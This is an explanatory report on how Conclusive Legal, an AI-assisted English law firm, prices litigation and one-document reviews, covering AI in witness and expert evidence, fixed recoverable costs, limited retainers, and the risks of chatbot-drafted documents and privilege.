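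*Godwin v Godwin*, a High Court decision of April 2026, shows how hard it is to prove afterwards that AI changed only the presentation of a witness statement. Two witnesses said they had written their own statements in Word and then used ChatGPT for grammar, spelling and presentation. Reed Smith reports that the original drafts were missing, so the judge could not be sure whose words he was reading and treated the evidence cautiously. Doughty Street Chambers' *The dangers of using AI to assist with witness statements* notes that both parties were litigants in person.

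Conclusive would have to keep AI out of the substance of these statements. Legal Futures says the firm's typical intermediate-track case has two witness statements. Fitzgerald says AI produces first drafts, but no one has reported whether it drafts witness statements. If it does, the fitter could not honestly make the proposed declaration, however carefully a solicitor checked the draft. The solicitor would have to interview him with open questions and write the statement from his answers. Software could transcribe the interview and check the finished statement against the documents. If it found a conflict, the solicitor could show the fitter the email and ask what he remembered, but should not suggest a better answer.

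The document review service would have a similar problem. A client may send in a polished witness statement written by a chatbot. Editing it cannot restore the witness's own account, so the solicitor would need the original notes or a fresh interview, which is hard to fit into a short fixed-price review. Telling clients to keep their first drafts would help.

### Expert evidence

The supplier blames the wholesaler's staff for leaving the door open, while the wholesaler blames the seal. A refrigeration engineer could test both explanations, but the parties need the court's permission to use expert evidence. The judge may tell them to share one expert. Experts owe their main duty to the court, even though the parties pay them.

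AI can draft the letter of instruction, organise the temperature logs and suggest questions for the other side's expert. The solicitor must choose an engineer with the right experience and ask neutral questions. An expert's report has to set out the substance of the instructions, so if the AI wrongly tells the engineer that no one reported a problem with the door, the court and the other side will see the mistake.

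The engineer may use AI too. In a survey of 525 expert witnesses cited in the interim report, 20 percent said they had used it in that role. The Council does not want to ban this, but it recommends that experts disclose AI use that generated or influenced the substance of a report, in enough detail for the court and the other side to test the evidence. Experts get more freedom than witnesses of fact like the fitter, who are there to say what they saw, because an expert's opinion can properly draw on a tool's analysis if the expert explains it.

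*UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reports a conference speech by Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, a senior judge who helped to lead the working group. She encouraged experts to disclose AI use immediately, without waiting for a rule to require it, and to discuss it with their solicitors beforehand. She expected a declaration to cover the method and why it was appropriate, and to name the tool only in exceptional cases. The speech did not create a legal duty, but she warned that experts who failed to disclose properly could face searching questions in cross-examination.

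The same article describes *Cornwall Council v M* (2026), a family case in which a social worker acting as an expert used Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, to help produce several assessments. The judge found that AI had influenced a significant part of the work and could not give it considerable weight. If a judge discounted the report by the supplier's engineer for the same reason, the supplier would have paid for evidence that barely helped. Conclusive could reduce the risk by asking about AI in its letter of instruction.

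### The trial

Before the trial, the parties assemble an indexed file of documents called the bundle, and each side's advocate usually writes a skeleton argument, a short outline of the case. AI can prepare the index, a chronology and a first draft of the skeleton, and the Council would not require a declaration for any of them. The advocate has to decide which points to drop. For example, the supplier might concede that the seal was loose and focus on showing that it let in too little warm air to spoil the stock.

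Either Renwick, the firm's solicitor-advocate, or an outside barrister could speak for the supplier at trial. Any practising solicitor can speak at a County Court trial, so experience matters more in this dispute than Renwick's extra qualification. Whoever speaks has to cross-examine the wholesaler's engineer and react at once to unexpected answers.

Renwick may already know the file, while a barrister takes a new look at documents that the firm's AI wrote and its solicitors approved. Renwick is the firm's only solicitor-advocate, so he may be unavailable if trials overlap. A barrister's fee is extra, so a client who wants Renwick has reason to ask early whether he will be free.

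Witnesses must not rehearse their evidence with AI. In *R v FGD*, a criminal case from June 2026, investigators found mock cross-examination questions and suggested answers from an AI tool on the complainant's phone. The Court of Appeal held this was unlawful coaching. The rules on coaching are the same in civil trials, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Court warns of witness coaching by AI*. Dechert warns that even an honest witness who sees a stronger version of events may drift towards it. Conclusive can explain to the fitter where he will sit and who will question him, but neither its solicitors nor its software should help him practise his answers. It should also warn him not to practise them with a chatbot on his own.

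### Why larger claims get individual quotes

Legal Futures reports that Conclusive quotes individually for multi-track claims because they are more complex. If the cold room had cost £400,000 and the wholesaler had also blamed the manufacturer of the cooling unit, there would be three parties and perhaps several experts. The intermediate track's three-day limit on trials would not apply. The judge would tailor the timetable and disclosure to the case, so the firm could not know at the start whether to price a four-day trial or a ten-day one.

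AI would help with the extra documents, but would not shorten the hearings or witness interviews. A claim of that size could also go to the High Court, where the supplier would need a barrister or a solicitor-advocate like Renwick to speak at trial. In the High Court's Business and Property Courts, stricter rules already apply to most trial witness statements. A solicitor who helps to prepare one must sign a certificate that it complies with those rules, which, according to the White Book, seem to stop generative AI from suggesting any of a statement's substance.

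## Working out what a fixed-price claim costs

Conclusive's price for taking a typical intermediate-track case to trial would be less than half of what the refrigeration company is likely to spend on its £60,000 claim. The rest would go on court fees, a barrister and an expert. If the company loses, it will probably owe the wholesaler more than it spent on its own case.

### The published prices

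Legal Futures gives these prices for work on a claim:

| Service | Fast track | Intermediate track |
|---|---|---|
| Letter before claim, with a 30-minute call | From £795 | From £1,195 |
| Starter pack, with two 90-minute strategy calls | £2,750 | £3,950 |
| Typical case to trial, with two witness statements and an expert | Not reported | £12,265 |

The £12,265 excludes the barrister's fee and other disbursements, such as court fees. The expert's bill is normally a disbursement too, so the price presumably covers the firm's work in instructing the expert but not the bill itself. The firm's website has a price for each stage, but Legal Futures reports only the price of the letter.

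Neither Legal Futures nor Dino says whether the prices include VAT. At 20 percent, VAT would add £2,453 to the £12,265. A VAT-registered business can normally reclaim it, but a private individual cannot. It is also unclear whether Renwick's fee for speaking at trial is extra, and whether the price covers mediation, a counterclaim or an application to the judge. The refrigeration company could need all of these, so it should ask before it buys the first letter.

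SRA rules require firms to publish prices for certain services, including the recovery of business debts of up to £100,000. A firm must give the total cost, or an average or range if it cannot give a total. It must also state what the price includes, what the disbursements are likely to be and whether VAT applies. These rules cover an unpaid invoice but not a boundary dispute. In every case, though, a solicitor must give the client the best possible information about the likely overall cost, at the start and as the case progresses. According to the SRA's *Transparency in price and service*, some of the most common complaints to the Legal Ombudsman are about costs that were unclear or differed from the estimate.

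### What the loser pays towards the winner's costs

On the fast and intermediate tracks, fixed recoverable costs depend on the claim's complexity, how far it got and how much money is involved. Each track has four complexity bands. Radcliffe Chambers' *Fixed Costs Slides* (2023) set out the intermediate-track bands:

- Band 1 is for claims with one issue in dispute and a trial of no more than a day, including defended debt claims.
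- Band 2 is for less complex claims with more than one issue.
- Band 3 is for more complex claims with more than one issue.
- Band 4 is for intermediate-track claims that do not suit the other bands.

The refrigeration company's claim is probably in band 2, because the two sides disagree about the seal, the door and the spoiled stock, and want three days for the trial. It would be in band 1 if the only question were whether the wholesaler had already paid.

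The main sums are running totals. A winner receives the sum for the last stage the case reached, plus separate fees for advocacy and some other work. Using the current tables from the Ministry of Justice, the company could recover these amounts if it won the full £60,000:

| How far the case gets | Conclusive's reported price | Recoverable, band 1 | Recoverable, band 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service of the defence | £3,950 (starter pack) | £3,452 | £8,762 |
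| Directions | Not reported | £10,129 | £15,149 |
| Inspection of documents | Not reported | £11,949 | £18,104 |
| Witness statements and expert reports | Not reported | £12,568 | £20,956 |
| Two weeks before trial | Not reported | £15,091 | £25,085 |
| Trial | £12,265 | £15,813 | £29,550 |

The band therefore matters more than anything in Conclusive's price list. Moving from band 1 to band 2 adds £13,737 to the sum recoverable at trial and a similar amount to what the company would owe if it lost. If the court changes the band during the case, it calculates the costs as if the new band had applied from the start.

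The fast track is less generous to someone chasing an ordinary debt. Defended debts normally go in band 1. There, the joiner with the £18,400 invoice could recover £599 if the café settled before the claim started, and £2,168 if it settled after that but before allocation. Conclusive charges at least £795 for the letter and £2,750 for the starter pack, so the joiner would be at least £196 short in the first case and £582 short in the second.

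Several other rules can change the amount. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Part 45*, a winner based in London or certain nearby areas receives 12.5 percent more if its lawyer also practises in one of those areas. The court can raise the fixed costs by half if the party paying them behaved unreasonably, or cut them by half if the party receiving them did, and it can award more in exceptional circumstances. A client who buys the starter pack but runs the case themselves is a litigant in person, and can recover at most two thirds of the sum for that stage.

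Claims with no monetary value need a notional one for these calculations. Parklane Plowden's *Fixed Costs Handout* (2023) gives £50,000 for an intermediate-track claim in band 2 and £75,000 for one in band 3. These values could apply to a boundary dispute handled by Ahmad, the firm's property specialist. But most claims about possession, disrepair or unlawful eviction from a home fall outside the scheme, so clients cannot use these tables to predict the costs of those claims.

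### When the firm charges less than the loser pays

In band 2, the wholesaler would owe £17,285 more for the solicitors' work than Conclusive charges for it. Under the traditional indemnity principle, a winner could not recover more in costs than it owed its own lawyer. Elsey's *The End-emnity Principle?* quotes an 1860 judgment that costs are not "given as a bonus to the party who receives them".

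Where costs are fixed, the court must award "neither more nor less" than the fixed sum under the Ministry of Justice's rules, unless both sides agree otherwise or an exception applies. In *Butt v Nizami*, the High Court held in 2006 that the indemnity principle did not apply to an older set of fixed costs, according to LCCSA's *Mohammed Butt v Christi Nizami* (2006), a case note from a London solicitors' association. The judge accepted that such a scheme "might over-reward in some cases and under-reward in others". An earlier ruling, which the association summarises in LCCSA's *Christi Nizami v Mohammed Butt* (2006), kept the principle for disbursements, so a winner cannot profit from an expert's bill.

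The wholesaler might still have an argument against paying the extra. Under section 60(3) of the Solicitors Act 1974, a client with a "contentious business agreement", a type of written fee agreement for court work, cannot recover more than the agreement requires them to pay. A fixed-price contract could be an agreement of this type, so the company should not count on a surplus when it decides whether to sue.

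If there is a surplus, Conclusive's contract with the client should settle who keeps it. Elsey advises law firms to make sure their contracts let them keep all the fixed costs, even if their normal charges would have been lower. If Conclusive did this, the wholesaler would in effect pay Conclusive £29,550 for a win, while a client who lost would pay £12,265. No one has reported what Conclusive's contract says.

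Before the intermediate track opened in October 2023, Elsey expected that clients would almost always have a shortfall to pay. Conclusive's prices could reverse that in band 2, but only if the client wins and the opponent pays.

### The £60,000 claim, line by line

The issue fee is 5 percent of the claim, or £3,000, and the hearing fee is £1,334, according to HM Courts and Tribunals Service's July 2025 guide, *Civil court fees (EX50)*. The government raised many court fees in July 2026, but the Ministry of Justice's *Court and tribunal fees* lists neither of these among the increases. The 5 percent is also charged on any interest the company claims, which this example ignores.

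Suppose the barrister charges £7,000 for a three-day trial and each side's engineer charges £4,000. These figures are guesses, so a real client should get quotes. The example uses band 2, leaves out the counterclaim and mediation, and excludes VAT because both companies can probably reclaim it.

| Item | Company pays | Company recovers if it wins | Company owes the wholesaler if it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
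| Solicitors' work | £12,265 | £29,550 | £28,652 |
| Advocacy | £7,000 | £7,123 | £7,123 |
| Engineer | £4,000 | £4,000 | £4,000 |
| Issue fee | £3,000 | £3,000 | None |
| Hearing fee | £1,334 | £1,334 | None |
| Total | £27,599 | £45,007 | £39,775 |

The wholesaler's figure for solicitors' work is £898 lower because the company normally prepares the trial bundle. The barrister's fee is not recoverable as a separate disbursement, because the fixed advocacy fee already covers that work. The law firm Weightmans quotes the rule, which allows reasonable disbursements but excludes any for work the fixed costs already cover.

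A full win would leave the company with £77,408 after costs if it kept the surplus. If Conclusive kept the surplus, or the court did not allow one, the company would have exactly £60,000. If the company lost, it would be £67,374 worse off, and it would also owe up to £15,000 if the counterclaim succeeded.

If all three professionals charged VAT on top of their fees, a private individual who could not reclaim it would pay £4,653 more than the total in the company's column. If that person won, they could normally recover VAT on the fixed costs as well.

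Settling early is much cheaper. If the wholesaler pays the full £60,000 after a £1,195 letter, the company keeps £58,805. If it instead offers £50,000 a week after filing its defence, the company will have spent £6,950 on the starter pack and the issue fee. The company ends up with £43,050 if the offer includes costs, but could end up with as much as £59,999 if the wholesaler pays fixed costs and the issue fee on top. Either way, there is no hearing fee to pay if the parties settle before it is due.

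Refusing an offer can be expensive too. If the wholesaler makes the £50,000 offer under Part 36 of the court rules, which governs formal settlement offers, and the judge awards only £40,000, the company will normally have to pay the wholesaler's legal costs from soon after the offer. Those costs could use up much of the award, even though the company won the case.

### When suing is worthwhile

The company can compare these results with not suing at all. Let *p* be its chance of winning, *D* the damages or debt, *R* the costs it recovers if it wins, *F* its own spending and *A* the opponent's costs if it loses. A win is worth *D + R − F*, and a loss costs *F + A*. Suing is worthwhile on average if:

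p(D + R − F) − (1 − p)(F + A) > 0

Rearranging gives:

p > (F + A) / (D + R + A)

For the £60,000 claim, *F + A* is £67,374. If the company keeps the surplus, *D + R + A* is £144,782, so its chance of winning must be above 47 percent. If it recovers only what it spent, *D + R + A* falls to £127,374, so its chance must be above 53 percent.

A wholesaler that loses may also be unable to pay. If *q* is the chance that it pays everything it owes after losing, and it otherwise pays nothing, the condition becomes:

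p > (F + A) / (q(D + R) + A)

| Chance that a losing wholesaler pays | Chance of winning needed if the company keeps the surplus | Chance needed if it recovers only what it spent |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 47% | 53% |
| 70% | 59% | 67% |
| 50% | 73% | 81% |

If the chance of payment is below about 26 percent, suing loses money on average even if the company is certain to win. Without the surplus, that threshold rises to about 32 percent. Checking the wholesaler's accounts could therefore be more useful than spending another hour on the particulars of claim.

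Making a reluctant defendant pay also costs money, though usually much less than the trial. A third-party debt order can make the wholesaler's bank pay the company directly. Applying for one costs £139 under the new fees discussed in Stephens Scown's *What the July 2026 Increase in Civil Court Fees Mean for Litigants* (2026). The company can add that fee and £98.50 in fixed costs to the debt, but that is little help if the account is empty.

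A claim that was not worth starting may be worth continuing. Suppose the starter pack counts towards the £12,265, and the company has bought it, paid the issue fee and received the defence. It has spent £6,950 whether or not it continues, and if it drops the claim now, it will normally owe the wholesaler £15,149 in fixed costs. Continuing is then worthwhile if the chance of winning is at least 31 percent when the company keeps the surplus, or 36 percent when it does not. A client who buys one stage at a time therefore can't stop for free, and the best time to get frank advice about the chances is before issuing the claim.

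These thresholds apply to a client who cares only about the average result. A small company that could not survive a £67,000 loss should want much better odds. The formula also covers only a complete win or a complete loss, but the judge might award part of the money.

### Hourly billing and other firms' fixed fees

Judges start from guideline hourly rates when they assess a solicitor's costs, and these rates give a rough idea of what a solicitor might charge by the hour. In the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Guideline hourly rates 2026*, the rate for a solicitor with more than four years' experience is £247 in the cheaper areas outside London and £393 for the most expensive London work. Experienced solicitors can charge more, and firms do not have to follow the guidelines.

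At £247 an hour, Conclusive's £12,265 would pay for about 50 hours, and the £29,550 that a band 2 winner can recover would pay for almost 120. A traditional firm that spent 120 hours on the case would charge £29,640, which is £17,375 more than Conclusive. With everything else the same, its client would need a 59 percent chance of winning for the claim to be worthwhile, compared with 47 or 53 percent for a client of Conclusive.

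But the traditional firm may also be more likely to win. Suppose the company has a 70 percent chance of winning with Conclusive. If the company would keep the surplus, the traditional firm would have to raise that chance to about 82 percent to justify its higher price. If the company would not keep it, 74 percent would be enough, because the wholesaler would pay for nearly all the extra hours after a win. Most of Conclusive's price advantage therefore depends on whether the company keeps the surplus.

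Other firms' published prices are hard to compare with Conclusive's because they cover different work. Saunders' *Price information* gives a typical fixed fee of £1,500 to £4,000, excluding VAT, for advice, a document review, a conference and a letter of claim. Conclusive's letter is cheaper but comes with only a 30-minute call. Its £3,950 starter pack is near the top of Saunders' range but also includes the claim form and particulars. A client with a complicated file might get better value from Saunders if its lawyers spend longer on the documents.

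Garfield is far cheaper for small debts. Its prices start at £2 for a polite reminder letter, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI law firm sends £2 debt-chaser letters* (2025). That letter can't replace advice on a disputed £60,000 contract, which is also well above Garfield's £10,000 limit.

Some firms still bill defended claims by the hour. Britton and Time do not normally offer fixed fees for litigation, and charge the solicitor's hourly rate for work outside their guide prices, after agreeing it with the client. Ashfords also charges by time for defended debt claims. Its *Pricing Options* tells clients that a court assessing their costs typically allows 60 to 80 percent. On the intermediate track, the fixed tables now normally replace that assessment, so a client billed by the hour cannot recover more simply because the solicitor worked longer.

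Fixed prices for stages of a claim are older than AI drafting. Irwin Mitchell, a large law firm, announced fixed-fee litigation for claimants in 2015 and criticised hourly rates as outdated and expensive. Conclusive's low prices therefore do not prove that its AI saves time. The firm could also have low overheads, be accepting small profits at first, or be underestimating how much work the cases will need.

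### Who pays for extra work

Suppose the fitter's email about the loose seal appears during disclosure, and the solicitor needs ten more hours to interview him again and rewrite his statement. A client paying £247 an hour would owe another £2,470. Under a fixed price, Conclusive would bear that cost if the work fell within the agreed stage, but the client would pay if the contract treated unexpected evidence as extra work. A useful quote would therefore include the number of witnesses, documents and rounds of correspondence it covers, and what the firm charges beyond that.

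Conclusive keeps more of a fixed fee by doing less work, so it has a financial reason to interview the fitter briefly or skim the supplier's emails. An hourly firm has the opposite incentive, to do more work even if some of it is unnecessary. AI could reduce the pressure to cut corners by making routine work cheaper. But if Conclusive set its prices assuming that checking a draft takes 30 minutes, a draft that needs three hours would still create that pressure.

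The way the client pays also affects the advice about settlement. A firm that charges for each stage earns more if the case continues. If the client has paid for the whole case in advance, the firm does less work for the same fee when the case settles early, unless it has to refund the unused stages. Chubb Bulleid's *Litigation/Dispute Resolutions Timescales & Fees* promises to reduce the fee if some stages prove unnecessary, which removes much of the firm's incentive to settle early.

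If Conclusive keeps the surplus from recovered costs, it also has an interest in how an offer is worded. Its client might reasonably prefer £58,000 including all costs to £50,000 plus £5,000 in costs, but the firm could earn more from the second offer. The solicitor must put the client's interests first, but the client may not notice the conflict unless someone explains it. A client could ask Conclusive to show how much the client and the firm would each receive from every settlement offer.

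## Using a solicitor for one document or one stage

Clients who do not want Conclusive Legal to run their whole case can pay it to check a single document. The firm accepts documents that clients wrote themselves, with or without AI. The client stays in charge of the dispute and sends the finished document to the court or the other side.

### What a review costs

Each review starts with a 15-minute call with a solicitor. The software then runs its check, and a solicitor makes corrections. Legal Futures says reviews come back within one working day, but Dino says only that the firm expects this in most cases, so a client with a deadline the next day should confirm the return time before paying.

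Reviewing a general document costs £295 for up to ten pages, plus £100 for every further five. A 24-page contract has 14 extra pages, which would add £300 if the firm charges the full £100 for the last four. The review would then cost £595, or £695 for same-day return.

Reviews of court documents and pre-action documents, such as a letter before claim, start at £595. No one has reported how many pages that covers. Having Conclusive write a fast-track letter before claim from scratch starts at only £200 more. For that, the client gets twice as long with the solicitor and a letter that does not carry over mistakes from a chatbot's draft. On the intermediate track the difference is £600, so a review makes more sense there if the client's draft is good.

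The solicitor's approval applies only to the version the solicitor saw. A client who then asks a chatbot to make the letter "more forceful" could put back an error the solicitor had removed.

### What a limited retainer has to say

Unbundling means hiring a lawyer for parts of a case and doing the rest oneself. The agreement with the lawyer is called a limited retainer. Its wording matters most when something goes wrong in a part the lawyer was not hired to handle.

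The leading case is *Minkin v Landsberg*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 2015. Sharon Minkin, an experienced accountant, had agreed a divorce settlement with her husband, but a judge refused to approve their draft order because it left out details of his debts. She hired a solicitor, Lesley Landsberg, to put the order into a form the court would accept. Minkin later regretted the settlement and sued Landsberg for failing to warn her against it. She lost because Landsberg had agreed only to redraft the order, not to advise on whether the deal was a good one.

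Legal Futures' *Court of Appeal gives explicit backing for “valuable” unbundling* (2015) sets out the principles that Lord Justice Jackson drew from earlier cases. A solicitor must do the agreed task and give any advice that is "reasonably incidental" to it. How much advice is required depends partly on the client, since an inexperienced client will expect warnings that an experienced one would not want to pay for. The solicitor and client can agree to narrow these duties, but the court may not accept that they did so unless the agreement is in writing.

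Landsberg had not expressly confirmed the limits of her work. She still won, but only after a four-day trial and an appeal. The judgment, which Family Law reproduces, describes an earlier case, *Hurlingham Estates v Wilde & Partners*, in which solicitors said their client had agreed that they would not advise on tax, but had no written record of this. The judge held them liable for failing to advise the client how to avoid a £69,455 tax charge. He said such a limit must be clear, and the client must understand how little they can rely on the solicitor.

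For a document review, good written terms would therefore state:

- which document, and which version of it, the solicitor will check
- which other papers the solicitor will read
- whether the review covers time limits, the evidence and the strength of the claim
- who will send or file the document, and by what date
- what the client has to do next

A fixed price per document also helps keep the limits of the solicitor's work clear. Legal Futures' *Unbundled legal services and hourly rates don’t mix, warns Law Society* reports advice to family lawyers that charging by the hour could make a retainer look broader than the solicitor intended.

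### Who is on the court record

A solicitor is "on the record" when the court's papers name the firm as acting for a party. The court and the other side then send documents to the firm. The firm normally stays on the record until someone files a notice of change or the court lets it withdraw.

A client who buys only a review remains a litigant in person and gives their own address to the court. The court sends any questionnaire with a deadline to the client, and Conclusive may never hear about it.

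The same can be true when a solicitor speaks at a single hearing. A client might hire Gavin Renwick, the firm's solicitor-advocate, to argue one application. The Law Society's *Do I need to go on the court record* tells solicitors in this position to set out what the client must do alone, and to give the judge a letter saying that they are there for that hearing only and do not intend to go on the record.

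### Problems outside the agreed task

A solicitor cannot ignore a danger just because the client did not ask about it. In *Crédit Lyonnais v Russell Jones & Walker* (2002), a tenant hired solicitors to help it end a lease early. They advised it correctly on serving the notice but did not mention that it also had to pay £11,500. The landlord refused to end the lease, and the court held the solicitors liable.

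The Court of Appeal's 2018 decision in *Lyons v Fox Williams* shows where the duty stops. Cathal Lyons, a senior manager at Ernst & Young in Moscow, was permanently disabled in a motorcycle accident. He hired Fox Williams to pursue a claim under one of his employer's insurance policies. His claim under a second policy, which covered long-term disability, ran out of time, and he sued the firm for not warning him.

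Lyons lost his claim against Fox Williams. According to Maitland Chambers' *Cathal Anthony Lyons v Fox Williams LLP (2018)*, solicitors must tell the client about risks they notice while doing the agreed work, but do not have to investigate matters the client has not asked them to handle. Fox Williams had copies of the disability policies, but did not need to study them for the agreed work. So a client who sends Conclusive a letter and a folder of 200 emails should not assume that the solicitor will read the folder.

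The barrister Whitehouse adds in *Professional negligence* that the danger usually has to be obvious to the solicitor but not to the client. Whitehouse advises clients who want help beyond the agreed task to ask for it clearly in writing.

A short call can also create a duty. Carol Miller rang a free helpline run by the law firm Irwin Mitchell six days after breaking her leg on holiday. The adviser told her she had three years to bring a claim, but did not tell her to notify the travel company straight away. The company's insurer later refused to pay because it had heard about the accident too late, and the company went into administration. Weekly Law Reports' *Miller v Irwin Mitchell LLP* (2024) records that the firm had to take reasonable care over the advice it gave, even though the call was free. But mentioning the time limit did not oblige it to protect her against every other risk.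 Conclusive's 15-minute call is part of a paid service, so a client has at least as strong a case for relying on what the solicitor says in it.

A signed disclaimer does not always protect a law firm. Legal Futures' *Firm ordered to pay ex-client £400k for negligent divorce advice* describes how Joanne Lewis's solicitors had her sign a statement that they could not say whether her divorce settlement was fair, because they lacked her husband's financial details. But they knew his pension was by far the largest asset. The judge held that they knew enough to tell her to seek a share of it, and ordered them to pay her £400,000.

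Lewis had a much stronger case than Minkin because she was vulnerable and inexperienced, and because her solicitors had started with a general retainer and narrowed it later. The judge's comments on price apply more widely. The firm argued that Lewis should bear some of the blame because she had chosen a budget service. The judge answered that a low price can limit how much work a solicitor does, but does not lower the standard that work must meet.

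### One letter, nine days before the time limit

Suppose a retailer owes a printing company £30,000 for brochures, and payment was due on 16 December 2020. The time limit for an ordinary contract claim is six years, so the printer has until about 16 December 2026 to start one. On 7 December 2026, it pays Conclusive £595 to check a letter before claim that a chatbot wrote. The letter gives the date of the debt and allows the retailer 14 days to reply.

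Conclusive corrects the wording and returns the letter the next day. Sending a letter does not pause the limitation period, so if the printer sends it at once and waits for an answer, the claim will already be out of time when the 14 days end on 22 December.

The solicitor should have warned the printer. Checking the letter involves reading the date of the debt and the time allowed for a reply, so the danger comes up during the agreed task, as the £11,500 payment did in *Crédit Lyonnais*. A term saying that Conclusive does not advise on time limits might not protect the firm, especially if the client had never sued anyone before.

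The right advice is to start the claim now. The court's rules on conduct before a claim allow for this, and the parties can ask the judge to pause the case while they exchange letters. The printer would pay a £1,500 issue fee and have four months to serve the claim form. It could instead ask the retailer to sign an agreement suspending the time limit, but a retailer that knows when the limit expires has little reason to sign.

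The case is harder if the letter mentions only "our overdue invoice" and the printer sends nothing else. Conclusive could argue that *Lyons* does not require it to investigate. But a letter before claim should explain the debt, so a missing date is a fault in the letter itself, and the solicitor should ask about it. The firm would have a much better defence if the printer had sent a new supply contract for review and the old invoice was somewhere in an attached folder.

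The printer could avoid the problem by asking at the start of the call what its deadline is, and getting the answer by email. Conclusive could ask on its upload form for the date of the dispute, and have a solicitor look at urgent cases before it takes payment for a review.

### What litigants in person risk with AI documents

AI makes it easy to write far too much. In 2026 the Employment Appeal Tribunal, which hears appeals from employment tribunals, issued a warning about AI after receiving a 300-page skeleton argument. A judge may miss a good point in a document that long. Conclusive would charge £6,095 to review 300 pages, even at its cheaper rate for general documents, so a sensible solicitor would tell the client to shorten the document first.

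Invented cases are a danger for litigants in person as well as lawyers. In *Harber v HMRC* (2023), a taxpayer appealing against a penalty gave the tribunal nine decisions that did not exist. The tribunal accepted that she had not known they were false, but she still lost. In *Olsen v Finansiel Stabilitet* (2025), a High Court judge narrowly decided against contempt proceedings over a fake case cited by two litigants in person. Litigants in person may get some sympathy for an honest mistake, but the other side can still ask for the costs of dealing with it.

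A citation can also be real but useless because the case doesn't support the argument. In *Zzaman v HMRC* (2025), the tribunal found this problem with cases cited in a taxpayer's AI-assisted argument. A solicitor who read the judgments would have noticed it, but a search for the case names would have shown only that the cases existed.

Courts are much less forgiving about procedure. In *Barton v Wright Hassall* (2018), a man suing his former solicitors without a lawyer emailed the claim form to their lawyers just before the deadline. They had not agreed to accept it by email, so it did not count, and by then his claim was out of time. The Supreme Court held by a majority that litigants in person must generally follow the same rules as everyone else. A solicitor hired only to review the claim form might not have caught the mistake, which was in how he sent it.

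### When the client has already told a chatbot

Suppose the printer also asked a public chatbot, "Some of the brochures came out slightly green. Do I have to mention it?" The retailer would want to see that message. Whether the printer can withhold it depends on legal privilege, which lets a party keep certain confidential communications from the other side.

Legal advice privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. In the 2013 *Prudential* case, the Supreme Court refused to extend it to accountants who advise on tax law. A chatbot is not a lawyer either, so this form of privilege is very unlikely to cover the printer's question.

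The printer would have a better argument under litigation privilege, which can protect confidential material made mainly for a court case that has started or is reasonably likely. This privilege does not require a lawyer, so a litigant in person can rely on it. The printer would have to show that it was preparing for litigation when it typed the question, and that the chat was confidential.

Confidentiality is the weak point. In a 2026 immigration case about solicitors' false citations, the Upper Tribunal said that pasting client letters into an open tool such as ChatGPT puts them in the public domain. If that also applies to what litigants type, the printer has probably lost any privilege. The statement seems too strong as a description of the technology, since other users cannot normally look up what someone typed. The tribunal was also discussing solicitors' duties to their clients, so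 another court might treat a litigant's private account differently, particularly if the provider had promised to keep its contents confidential.

If the chat is not privileged, the printer may have to disclose it with its other relevant documents. Deleting it would make things worse. The printer should keep the chat and tell the solicitor about it during the call, so that the solicitor does not claim in the letter that the brochures were perfect. Even if the chat were privileged, a witness asked about the colour problem at trial would have to answer truthfully.

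A client who pastes a solicitor's privileged advice into a public chatbot could lose that privilege. Sending the same facts to Conclusive is much safer, because the client is then asking a law firm for legal advice, which legal advice privilege exists to protect. This should not change merely because the firm's software reads the message first.

### The £1,488 AI subscription

Litigants in person can sometimes recover the cost of AI tools from the losing side. *Court allows successful LiPs to recover cost of AI legal research tool* (Rose, 2026) reports a High Court decision from November 2026 about a couple in their seventies who could not afford legal advice. A judge had made a suspended possession order against them after finding they had broken their tenancy agreement. They appealed without a lawyer and won, using a specialist legal AI tool that cost £1,488. Their landlord, a housing association,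 accepted that it owed them costs but refused to pay for the subscription, which it called an overhead.

Mr Justice Sweeting made the couple's opponent pay for their AI subscription. He treated it as a possible disbursement and asked whether they had spent the money reasonably and proportionately on the case. They had bought the subscription just for the litigation, with money borrowed from a relative, and had used it to find authorities and prepare their arguments. Legal research mattered because the appeal was mainly about the meaning of a contract. The judge called their submissions "careful, reasonably focused and ultimately successful". He also thought it would be odd if lawyers could use AI in litigation while litigants in person effectively could not.

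The judge stressed that such subscriptions would not automatically be recoverable. Someone who already paid for a general chatbot at work would have a weaker claim, as would someone whose tool produced 300 pages of argument.

The decision may also help less in Conclusive's usual fast-track and intermediate-track cases, where the loser could argue that the fixed costs already cover legal research.

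### Could the winner recover a review fee?

Part 46 of the Civil Procedure Rules allows litigants in person, including companies without a lawyer, to recover reasonable payments for legal services relating to the conduct of the case. A solicitor's fee for reviewing and correcting a document is plainly a payment for legal services. Sweeting held that the couple's AI subscription did not qualify, because they had used the tool to do their own legal work.

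Conclusive's fees are more likely to be recoverable because it is a law firm. In *Agassi v Robinson* (2005), the tennis player Andre Agassi tried to recover the cost of tax advisers who had helped him with an appeal. The Court of Appeal held that "legal services" in this rule meant services provided by a lawyer or under a lawyer's supervision. AI reviews sold by an unregulated company without a lawyer would probably not qualify.

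But a review fee would probably count towards the two-thirds cap on what a litigant in person can recover, while disbursements such as the subscription are exempt. The joiner with the £18,400 invoice could recover £2,168 with a solicitor if the café settled after the claim started but before allocation. Without a solicitor, the limit is £1,445. Two reviews at £595 each would fit within that and leave £255 towards the joiner's own time.

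A client on the small claims track should not expect to recover the solicitor's fee from the other side, even after winning. The same is true of the fee for a general contract review unrelated to a court case.

### AI alone, a review or a solicitor for the whole case

A client can start by dividing the fee by the sum at stake, which gives the increase in the chance of winning needed to cover the fee. A £595 review of a £1,000 claim has to raise that chance by about 60 percentage points, which is unrealistic. The review has to add 12 points for a £5,000 claim and two for the printer's £30,000 claim.

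The sum is not enough on its own. The Law Society also tells solicitors to consider the complexity of the case and the client's needs and abilities, according to Legal Futures' *Law Society sets out groundrules for offering unbundled services*. These are rough starting points:

| | AI alone | AI plus reviews | Solicitor runs the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum at stake | Up to £5,000 | £5,000 to £25,000 | Over £25,000, or a home or business |
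| Complexity | The other side admits the debt or has no real defence | One or two disputed points | Experts, a counterclaim or several parties |
| Deadlines | None that could end the claim soon | Weeks away, and the client can keep track of them | Days away, or hard to work out |

The client should usually follow the answer furthest to the right. A few reviews would normally be enough for a £20,000 claim with one disputed point, but if the time limit is nine days away, the client should pay a solicitor to start the claim and could then take over again. If a £2,000 claim needs an expert, however, a solicitor's fees could exceed the debt, and the client would do better to settle or drop the claim.

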